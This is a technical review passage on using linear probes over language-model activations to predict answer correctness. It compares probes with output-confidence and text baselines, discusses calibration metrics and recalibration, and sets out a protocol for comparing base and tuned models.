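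These five studies tried to predict only instruction-tuned or reasoning models. The closest evidence for base models is Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models, which also found a small difference on questions that only one of them answered correctly. The most informative baseline for a pre-answer probe on a base model would combine a strong text embedding with the activations of a second base model of similar ability. The gain from adding the target's own activations, measured on all the questions, would be a lower estimate of what is specific to the target, because any private information that overlaps with the baseline would be attributed to the baseline.

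## Output confidence and calibration

The probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens of its answer roughly measure its confidence, and they can be read without a probe. A probe has to separate correct from incorrect answers better than these probabilities do to show that the activations are worth reading.

### Scores from the model's output

Write *p*ᵢ for the probability the model gave to token *i* of its answer. For an answer of *n* tokens,

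mean log-probability = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

minimum log-probability = the smallest log *p*ᵢ

Suppose the two tokens of "dry ice" have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. Their mean log-probability is −0.36 and the minimum is −0.69. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.70 at every token has the same mean, but its minimum is −0.36. The minimum reveals a single doubtful token that the mean can hide among several near-certain ones. If the log-probabilities were summed instead of averaged, the longer answer would score lower just for having more tokens.

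Both scores measure confidence in a particular wording. If a model divides its probability between "dry ice" and "frozen carbon dioxide", each answer gets a low score even though both are right. Solved examples in the prompt reduce this problem by showing the model what style of answer to give. The scores should cover only the answer, because an explanation adds many predictable words.

P(True) requires a second prompt that includes the question and the model's answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of the token that means "true". *Stated confidence* is a number, or a phrase such as "almost certain", that the model writes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses "P(True)" differently, for a number the model writes in a second call, which is a stated confidence by this definition.

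| Score | What it requires | Can a base model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or minimum log-probability | The probabilities of the answer's tokens | Yes |
| P(True) | A second prompt and the probability of one token | Yes, preferably with solved examples |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase written by the model | Only with solved examples, and it may just imitate their numbers |

Log-probabilities are the safest choice for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because they don't require an extra prompt, which one model might handle better than the other.

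*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports two of these scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75, and stated confidence, which the model chose from ten phrases, had 0.71. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 instead gave 0.73, and asking for a single digit in a shorter prompt gave 0.68.

The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.29, so they contain partly different information. If they were independent and normally distributed within each class, their combined AUROC would be about 0.81. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would then beat either score alone but not the two together. A strong baseline therefore includes every output score the model can produce.

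All these scores require an answer, so they are natural baselines for a post-answer probe. The equivalent baseline for a pre-answer probe is the highest probability or the entropy of the distribution over the first answer token. The final layer's activation at the end of the prompt fully determines that distribution, but a linear probe on the activation can't reproduce either measure exactly because neither is a linear function of it.

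### Ranking without calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, including any ties. Applying a strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, to every score preserves that order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Calibration depends on the scores' actual values. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, divides the answers into bins by score, often ten bins, and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy:

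ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between each score *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 of the first 50 right and 10 of the other 50. Three probes score the answers.

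| Probe | Score for the first 50 | Score for the other 50 | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

A and B rank the answers identically, but B's scores are far too high. C is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell the two groups apart. Its Brier score is nevertheless better than B's, because the Brier score combines two things. When all the answers in a group share one score,

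Brier score = average of (score − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first term measures miscalibration and the second measures how mixed the groups are. For B they are 0.1625 and 0.16. Perfect recalibration would remove the first term and leave B equal to A.

Calibration and discrimination can also diverge in real models. On TriviaQA, Kumaran and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B's stated confidence was better calibrated than Gemma's (ECE of 0.06 against 0.12) but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.65 against 0.71).

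Meyer and colleagues report a more extreme case. DeepSeek Flash answered 90 of 99 TriviaQA questions correctly, then gave its confidence in each answer in a second call. Its confidence ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920, but was too low, averaging 0.78 when 91% of the answers were correct. Its Brier score was 0.132. Assigning 0.91 to every answer would have given a better Brier score, 0.083, despite an AUROC of 0.5.

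#### Three cautions about calibration scores

The Brier score depends on the model's accuracy. If every answer is given the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy, the Brier score is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, although in both cases the confidence does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Raw Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare models of different accuracy.

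ECE is biased upwards in small samples, because each bin's accuracy varies by chance and every deviation counts as error. With bins of ten answers, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.91 would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average. For Claude Sonnet 5, Meyer and colleagues report an ECE of 0.048 for the confidence given with the answer and 0.075 for the confidence given in a second call. They used 99 questions in ten bins, so the difference is weak evidence that the first is better calibrated. The second call has the higher AUROC, 0.959 compared with 0.937, but the sample included only eight wrong answers.

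Marking correct answers as wrong also makes a score look overconfident. If a rule rejects 5% of correct answers at random, a perfectly calibrated score with an average of 0.80 appears to have an ECE of 0.04. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong. They corrected four labels for DeepSeek and three for Claude, and dropped one disputed question. These changes raised measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.91 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.92 for Claude.

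### Recalibration on held-out questions

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the probability of being right. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new score = logistic(*a* × log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *b*)

With *a* = 1.50 and *b* = −3.04, probe B's scores of 0.95 and 0.75 become 0.80 and 0.20. Its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.16. Its AUROC stays at 0.80, as it would for any positive *a*.

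Temperature scaling is simpler. It sets *b* to 0 and divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature. It can't repair probe B, because a score above 0.5 always stays above 0.5. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any curve that never decreases. It can map different scores to the same value, and these ties may change the AUROC slightly.

The experimenter needs separate questions for training the probe, fitting the recalibration curve and testing the result. Fitting the curve on the probe's training questions would make the recalibrated scores far too confident on new questions. Fitting it on the test questions would make the measured ECE too low.

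Recalibrating each dataset or fold with its own curve can change a pooled AUROC, because scores from different groups shift relative to each other. A report should therefore specify whether one curve or several were used.

Good calibration overall doesn't mean that a probe catches most errors. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on hard mathematics problems, not trivia. Their probe for Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.024, even before temperature scaling. It still gave a score of 0.5 or more to 81% of the failed solutions in which one step had made the right answer unreachable.

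The low ECE and the missed errors are compatible because only about 17% of the solutions were wrong. A constant score of 0.83 would be perfectly calibrated but would miss every error at a cut-off of 0.5. The miss rate also differed between kinds of failure, which an average over all solutions does not show. It was 47% for solutions that remained recoverable until the end.

### How further training affects the comparison

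A tuned model's overconfidence can matter when comparing AUROCs, even though AUROC ignores calibration. The overconfidence is irrelevant only if training changed the answers' scores by one increasing function. Training acts on the probabilities of individual tokens, and even a uniform change to those probabilities can reorder the answers.

Suppose training doubles all the model's logits, the raw values that it converts into probabilities. This squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. Take two questions with one-token answers:

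| Question | Other possible tokens | Answer's probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One, at 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Second | 55, at 0.01 each | 0.45 | 0.97 |

The most probable token is unchanged, so greedy decoding gives the same answers and the labels don't change. But the first answer used to have the higher score, and now the second one does. If the first is correct and the second incorrect, output confidence no longer ranks this pair correctly. A probe on an earlier layer could be unaffected, in which case its advantage over output confidence would grow without any improvement in the activations.

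Orgad and colleagues' results for Mistral-7b at the exact answer fit this pattern. The probe beat the lowest-logit score by 4 points in the base model and by 10 in the tuned model, almost entirely because the lowest-logit score was worse in the tuned model. Training may not be the only cause, since the two models had different prompts and gave different answers. Reporting only the gap would not show which score had changed.

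The best-known evidence on how training affects calibration comes from models that are now several generations old. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A model trained further on human feedback was not well calibrated, although adjusting its temperature corrected most of the error. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after further training. Both results concern the probabilities that the models assigned to answer options.

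Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that reinforcement learning often rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An incorrect answer then gets the same reward whether the model was confident or guessing, so calibration can worsen while accuracy improves.

Some developers add a reward based on the Brier score. If a model states a confidence *c* and has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

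*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the reward favours reporting confidence honestly. Further training can therefore improve or harm calibration, depending on the reward. Sarfati and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues, and Meyer and colleagues all measured confidence in models that had already been trained further, so their results can't show how far calibration on trivia differs between a current base model and its tuned version.

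### Testing what activations add

The direct test has three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the output scores alone.
2. Fit a second one on the same training questions, using the output scores and the activations.
3. Compare the two AUROCs on held-out questions, with a paired bootstrap for the difference.

The gain from adding activations to output scores is the AUROC of the two combined minus the AUROC of the output scores alone. Comparing output scores with a probe that uses only activations doesn't measure this gain, since two predictors can perform equally well using different information. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), one baseline had an AUROC of 0.681 and the activations alone had 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline.

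Output scores can have almost no effect on a probe that combines them with activations, because there may be thousands of activations and only a few scores. Kirin's earlier method used PCA to compress 24,576 activations and a few other features together. In one experiment the other features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe was almost the same as the one on activations alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and adding the other features afterwards.

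Another solution is to train the probe first, then fit a second regression on the output scores with the probe's score as one extra input. This regression has to use probe scores from questions outside the probe's training set. Otherwise it learns to rely on scores that separate correct from incorrect answers much better than they will on new questions.

#### A looped model on logic questions

Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The main task was synthetic logic, not trivia. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown from a few facts and rules. The probe used activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in solutions that had not stated an answer by that point.

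On the first set of questions, the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the mean and minimum log-probability of those 48 tokens. That suggests a gain of 0.243, but the baseline contained no information about each question's difficulty, so Kirin generated 1,164 new questions and added six features, including prompt length and the number of proof steps.

| Baseline, second set | Baseline alone | With activations | Gain (95% interval) |
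|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

Adding the question features reduced the gain by about two-thirds. The first row uses the old way of combining inputs, but this probably matters little because the baseline is so close to chance. Kirin calls the gain of 0.053 unresolved because its interval includes zero. The held-out set had only 59 incorrect answers, and the result also depended on how the program assigned questions to folds. Across 31 assignments, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

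When Kirin compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same question, the probe still ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the same text reached 75%, so this result is not evidence that the probe used information a reader couldn't find in the text.

These gains may not carry over to trivia, because activations usually add less to a stronger baseline. Kirin's log-probabilities came from the opening of the reasoning and were barely better than chance, while the log-probabilities of Gemma's finished trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.75.

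#### A preset margin on mathematics problems

Subhnil and colleagues used 35,854 hard mathematics problems and two sizes of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their baseline predicted whether a solution was correct from eleven features of its text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked or revised its work. It did not use log-probabilities, so the experiment measures a gain over the visible text rather than over output confidence.

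The probe, a small neural network that could use every step of the solution so far, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text features. Before testing, Subhnil and colleagues had decided that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if it led by at least 0.05. This one led by 0.03 to 0.04, so it failed, even though the interval for the difference excluded zero. With so much data, a small difference can be statistically clear. Fixing the margin in advance prevents researchers from deciding afterwards that such a difference is large enough to matter.

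Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by between 0.034 and 0.041. The probe alone outperformed the text features by about the same amount, so the text features added little information beyond the probe's score.

### Stated confidence in TriviaQA activations

A probe trained to predict correctness might detect the confidence the model is about to state. Kumaran and colleagues tested for both correctness and stated confidence in Gemma's activations on 3,000 TriviaQA questions. Each prompt contained the question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence phrase. At several tokens in each layer, one linear probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and another predicted the stated confidence.

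Both could be read from the activations at the line break after the answer. They were readable at earlier layers there than at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its confidence. The line break comes before the request for confidence, so the activations there can't depend on that request. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically and uses the result later.

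They tested this by changing the activations. They took 25 correct answers with the highest stated confidence and 25 with the lowest, and subtracted the low-confidence group's average activation from the high-confidence group's. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Because all 50 answers were correct, the difference can't simply represent correctness. Replacing the activation at the line break with one from a question with higher or lower confidence also moved the stated confidence towards that question's level.

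Making the same changes one token later had no effect, although probes could also predict correctness and stated confidence there. A probe's success at a token is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the activation there.

In the study, six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including the mean and minimum, explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%. This may be an underestimate, because a separate analysis with a different penalty on the probe's weights gives about 75% for the activations at the same token. At the last token before the answer, where a pre-answer probe reads, the corresponding figure was about 20%.

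The 38% refers to predicting stated confidence, not correctness. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.71, so much of its variation is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and activations could predict that part without detecting any errors. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes for correctness, but did not combine them with the log-probabilities. Repeating their analysis with correctness as the target would show how much Gemma's activations add to the 0.75 AUROC from its token probabilities.

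## Comparing models of different size, family and training

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Model A answers 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, while model B answers 70% and 30%. Both have an accuracy of 50%. A score that detects only whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B. For 100 questions, the calculation is:

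| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (easy, hard) | 45, 5 | 35, 15 |
| Incorrect answers (easy, hard) | 5, 45 | 15, 35 |
| Pairs in the right order | 45 × 45 = 2,025 | 35 × 35 = 1,225 |
| Tied pairs | 450 | 1,050 |
| AUROC | (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90 | (1,225 + 525) / 2,500 = 0.70 |

The score uses no information about either model, so the 20-point gap can't come from self-knowledge. It arises because A's accuracy falls more sharply as the questions get harder. Such a gap can appear even when both models answer the same questions and have equal overall accuracy.

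Subtracting the AUROC of a difficulty-only baseline gives both models a gain of 0, which is correct here. Gains are harder to compare when the baselines differ, because AUROCs aren't additive. With normally distributed scores, an independent private signal with an AUROC of 0.70 by itself adds about 0.07 to a baseline of 0.70 but only about 0.02 to a baseline of 0.90. A comparison therefore needs to include each baseline's AUROC as well as the gain.

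### Seven models from GPT-2 to Qwen

Roy and colleagues tested probes on 500 TriviaQA questions in seven models. Six are base models: two versions of GPT-2 and four models from Pythia, a series that EleutherAI trained at many sizes on the same dataset, The Pile. The seventh is an instruction-tuned Qwen model.

| Model | Accuracy | Best probe AUROC | Output confidence AUROC | Depth of best layer |
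|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 45% |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 47% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 25% |
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 9% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 85% |

The probe column gives the best AUROC from five positions (the end of the prompt and the first four tokens of the answer). Confidence is the product of the answer's token probabilities, adjusted for length. The last column gives the depth of the best layer at the end of the prompt.

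The Pythia models allow the cleanest comparison of sizes because they share training text and general design. Accuracy and output confidence rise with every increase in size. The probe's AUROC rises up to 1.4 billion parameters and then falls by 0.066. Each of the last two AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.025, so the fall is a little under two standard errors of the difference and could be chance. The results don't show that larger models have worse probes, but they don't support the idea that the score rises steadily with size either.

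Which of the two largest Pythia models scores higher depends on the token. At the end of the prompt, Pythia-1.4B scores 0.663 and Pythia-6.9B scores 0.603. Four tokens into the answer, the scores are 0.580 and 0.604. The researchers also used different programs to record activations, one for the five smaller models, including Pythia-1.4B, and another for the two largest, including Pythia-6.9B.

The choice of classifier probably matters less here. When Roy and colleagues varied the weight penalty, the number of PCA components or the type of probe, AUROC changed by at most about 2 points.

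Taking the best of five positions and many layers inflates every score in the probe column. If every pair of a model's position-layer combinations had a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be about 0.03 for Pythia-160M, which has few correct answers, and 0.02 for Pythia-6.9B. Output confidence involves no choice of layer, yet it still beats the probe in every model with at least 410 million parameters. However, it requires the whole answer.

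Roy and colleagues conclude that models under 400 million parameters have no reliable signal in their activations. Pythia-160M fits that conclusion, but GPT-2 Small doesn't. Its best probe scores higher than the best probe of either 7-billion-parameter model, with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.75, not adjusted for selecting the best probe. Even at the end of the prompt, GPT-2 Small scores 0.619, slightly above Pythia-6.9B's 0.603.

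The best layer for Pythia-410M is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues identify it as the embedding layer and warn that it may be an artefact. The AUROC of 0.631 there means that either the prompts ended with different tokens or the layers were recorded or numbered incorrectly.

Several other figures in this preprint don't agree:

- The text puts confidence 0.157 ahead of the probe for Pythia-6.9B, but the table gives 0.101. The larger gap matches the probe's AUROC four tokens into the answer, 0.604.
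- For Qwen, the corresponding gaps are 0.087 and 0.081.
- A separate chart gives lower accuracies, such as 28% for Pythia-1.4B instead of 33.3%. A third of 500 questions is also not a whole number.
- The text places the strongest signal in Pythia-1.4B at the end of the prompt, where the AUROC is 0.663, but the best AUROC over all positions is 0.726.

Using different layers for the two tables could explain the last discrepancy. None of these problems reverses the finding that confidence did better in the larger models, but they make small differences between the probes hard to trust.

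Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same probe AUROC, 0.660 and 0.671, although their accuracy differs by 20 points. This similarity doesn't show that instruction tuning has no effect because, as Roy and colleagues point out, the models also differ in architecture and training text, and effects in opposite directions could cancel. They recommend comparing a base model with its own tuned version, such as the two versions of Llama-3-8B.

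### Six models against a text baseline

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used far more questions and included a question-only baseline. They chose each model's layer on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained and tested difference-of-means probes on nearly 50,000 others. They gave all six models the same instruction and three solved examples.

For the baseline, an OpenAI embedding model turned each question into 3,072 numbers. The researchers trained a logistic regression on these numbers to predict each model's correctness. They also trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

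| Model | Probe | Text, logistic | Text, XGBoost | Probe minus logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.896 | −0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.853 | +0.067 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.847 | −0.049 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.834 | −0.055 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.898 | −0.050 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.846 | −0.055 |

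In the five smaller models, the probe's AUROC ranges from 0.734 to 0.804, but it is always between 0.048 and 0.055 below that of the logistic baseline. Almost all the variation between the five probe scores therefore also appears in the baseline, which doesn't use the models' activations. Some models probably make errors that are easier to predict from the question, as in the opening example. Differences in marking errors or in how often the models decline to answer could also raise or lower both scores together.

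Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count "I don't know" as an incorrect answer. Only some of their models gave such answers, and the probe scored them even lower than most ordinary mistakes. This could have raised those models' AUROCs, so the treatment of refusals is worth checking.

Llama 3.3 70B is the exception. It has the highest probe score and the lowest logistic baseline, and its probe beats that baseline by almost 7 points. The probe trails XGBoost by 0.027, the smallest deficit of the six. This is consistent with a larger model containing more information about whether its answers are correct that a text classifier can't recover. But only one of the models has 70 billion parameters, and it differs from the others in more than size.

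None of these differences measures how much information the activations contain beyond the text, because the two predictors use different classifiers. A logistic probe can cancel shared noise, and with almost 50,000 questions it might close or reverse the gap of 0.05.

The abstract's claim that the probe outperforms the baselines applies mainly to datasets other than TriviaQA. In the paper's main results table, the probe trained on TriviaQA beat the best baseline by 6 to 12 points on people's birth years and by 7 to 22 points on the countries of cities. On Olympic medals, it ranged from 4 points below the best baseline to 10 points above it.

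The text classifier may have learned which TriviaQA topics a model finds hard, and that wouldn't help much on other datasets. The probe's signal transferred better, but it could still reflect something general, such as how famous a person or city is.

The study provides little evidence about base models. Llama 3.1 8B may be one, since it is the only model listed without a label indicating further training. When asked for its confidence before answering TriviaQA questions, it gave numbers with an AUROC of 0.502. A base model might well score this low, but the tuned Ministral did hardly better, at 0.515, so the missing label is the main reason to think Llama 3.1 8B is a base model.

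### Size and the kind of mistake

The largest comparison of probe scores across model sizes concerns tool calls, where a model must choose a program and supply its inputs. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 750 tasks to each of 18 tuned models. They trained post-answer probes at the last token of the call and kept only models that got at least 80% of the calls right.

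Probes on the four models with 70 billion parameters had AUROCs about 0.06 higher than probes on models with around 8 billion. Each test set had 225 calls, of which perhaps 35 were wrong, so one AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Averaging over several models makes the difference more reliable, but four large models are still a small sample.

Yeats and colleagues doubt that accuracy explains the difference. Among nine models of around 8 billion parameters, accuracy explained only 0.5% of the variation in AUROC. However, those nine accuracies all lie between 83.6% and 88.8%, a range so narrow that a strong relation might not show. Two larger models, with 14 and 70 billion parameters, provide better evidence. They were only about 85% accurate, but their AUROCs were about 0.08 higher than those of the smaller models.

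The same study compares two models that come from one base model but had different further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had probe AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the layer, while Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, tuned for tool use, had 0.72 to 0.83. Yeats and colleagues describe this as a controlled experiment, but the two models make very different mistakes:

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B |
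|---|---|---|
| Incorrect calls | 46.9% | 16.4% |
| Calls with the wrong data type | 37.1% | 5.1% |
| Share of errors that are data-type errors | 79% | 31% |

A data-type error, such as text where the program expects a number, may be much easier to detect than a plausible but wrong value. Llama's higher AUROC could therefore come from making more data-type errors. The researchers excluded this Llama model from their main analysis because it made so many mistakes.

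On trivia, a base model can get a higher AUROC than its tuned version if some of its errors are obvious, such as writing a new question instead of an answer, while the tuned version makes only factual mistakes. Reporting the AUROC separately for each kind of error, always against the same correct answers, would show whether these obvious errors explain the higher score.

### A base model and its tuned version

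A base model and its instruction-tuned version normally have the same architecture, number of layers and width. They usually share a tokeniser too, so identical text becomes identical tokens. Comparing them therefore avoids many of the differences between Pythia and Qwen. Their answers can still differ, as Khalil and Mourad's results for the base and tuned Gemma 3 27B showed.

Orgad and colleagues provide the most useful pairs for TriviaQA. The probe's AUROC was slightly higher for the tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b than for the base versions, but most of the output scores in the paper's appendix changed much more. All the values in this table come from the exact answer:

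| AUROC on TriviaQA | Mistral-7b, base | Mistral-7b, tuned | Llama-3-8b, base | Llama-3-8b, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Lowest logit | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Probe minus best output score | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

For both base models, the lowest token probability separates right from wrong answers as well as the probe does. The probe does better for both tuned models, mainly because their token probabilities are worse predictors than those of the base models.

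P(True) moves in the opposite direction, rising by 18 points for Mistral and 6 for Llama, perhaps because tuned models handle the question "Is the proposed answer true or false?" better. The effect of tuning on "output confidence" can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which score the experimenter uses.

Roy and colleagues' base models fit this pattern, since confidence matched or beat the probe in the larger ones, but their tuned Qwen doesn't, because confidence beat the probe by 8 points. The mismatch might come from training the probe on only 400 questions, which could weaken it, or from using different tokens and confidence scores.

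The effect of tuning at the end of the question also varies with the dataset. These are changes in AUROC from the base version to the tuned version:

| Dataset | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts), no documents supplied | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Film roles | −0.03 | −0.02 |

The difference between base and tuned models has the same sign in both families on each dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Tuning might change how readable the signal is for only some kinds of question. But Orgad and colleagues gave base and tuned models different prompts and dropped refusals, so the prompt or the selection of answers might also explain the pattern.

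For pre-answer activations, the four-cell calculation used earlier for prompt formats can separate some of these causes. The base model replaces format A, the tuned model replaces format B, and both receive the same plain text. If both sets of activations predict the tuned model's labels equally well, tuning hasn't made the model's correctness easier to read from its activations, even if the tuned model's ordinary AUROC is higher than the base model's.

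### Carrying a probe from a base model to its successors

As with prompt formats, applying the base model's probe unchanged to the tuned model is a stricter test than fitting a new probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran this test on harmful requests, not trivia.

The main dataset, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, it contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a program, with killing a person. Each label records whether the prompt is safe, not whether a model refused it.

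Tsatsos trained logistic probes on four base models and applied each probe to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. All the models were given the prompts as plain text without a chat template, and the probes used activations averaged over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training data and tested the probes on types of prompt that were not in it.

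| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Base probe on tuned model | Tuned model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

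The transferred probe's score changes by about 1 point on the distilled models and by −1 to +3 points on the tuned ones. New probes trained on the tuned models score 2 to 5 points higher than the base models' own probes. The measured effect of tuning therefore depends on whether the experimenter reuses the old probe or trains a new one.

The scores stay similar even though the activations change. Tsatsos measured the angle between the difference of class means in each base model and in its successors, and found rotations of 17° to 35°. If both classes had spherical normal distributions and only this rotation *θ* mattered, a probe trained on one model and used on the other would keep a fraction cos *θ* of the separation between the classes. At 30°, it would keep 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.80 only to about 0.77.

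On the distilled models, the transferred probes achieved 88% to 98% of the separation of the models' own probes, more than expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts under distillation. An angle of 30° is therefore weak evidence that training has altered one signal in particular.

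The amount of change also depends on the kind of further training, so results for one kind may not apply to another. In a preliminary run, checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. For the distilled models, the similarities were between 0.79 and 0.96.

A trivia test would be harder because tuning can change which questions a model answers correctly, so a fixed probe may have to predict new labels from new activations. The safety labels are the same for a base model and its successors, so only the activations change. For trivia, the experimenter would need to score the base model's probe on the tuned model's activations twice, once with each model's labels. A drop in performance only with the tuned model's labels would point to changed answers, while a drop with both sets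 of labels would point to changed activations.

Another problem for comparisons between models is that their order by gain over a text baseline can depend on the test set. In the study, the four base models' probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set of prompts, mostly from a benchmark called OR-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B had the second-largest lead on the first set and the smallest on the second.

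### A protocol for comparing two models

The following procedure is for a pre-answer probe. It works best for comparing a base model with its tuned version, but it also works for models of different sizes or families.

1. **Use the same questions and marking rule.** *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) has a suitable design. It gives the base and tuned Qwen2.5-7B the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions, decodes greedily up to 50 tokens and matches the answers against the same lists of accepted names. A hand check of both labelled classes is also necessary, because a few wrongly rejected answers distort the AUROC more when a model is highly accurate. The treatment of refusals has to be the same for both models.

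2. **Use several prompts.** Both models should receive every prompt, including a plain one with solved examples that the base model can follow. A chat template can be an extra condition for the tuned model. The experimenter then checks whether the difference between the models has the same sign with each prompt.

3. **Choose the layer inside the training data.** Models with different numbers of layers should have the same number of candidates, for instance nine layers at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the depth. Otherwise the deeper model has more chances to get a high score by luck. For a base model and its tuned version, one shared layer is a useful second measurement. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses layer 12 in this way for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B when it looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

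4. **Give both probes the same number of inputs and training examples.** Pythia-160M has 768 numbers in each activation and Pythia-6.9B has 4,096, so a probe on the larger model has more weights to fit. PCA can reduce both to, say, 100 components. The experimenter should standardise the activations first, because a few very large values could otherwise dominate the components. Keeping 95% of the variance, as Roy and colleagues did, doesn't equalise the probes, because the number of components then varies. A second run with all the activation values shows whether the reduction removed useful information from one model.

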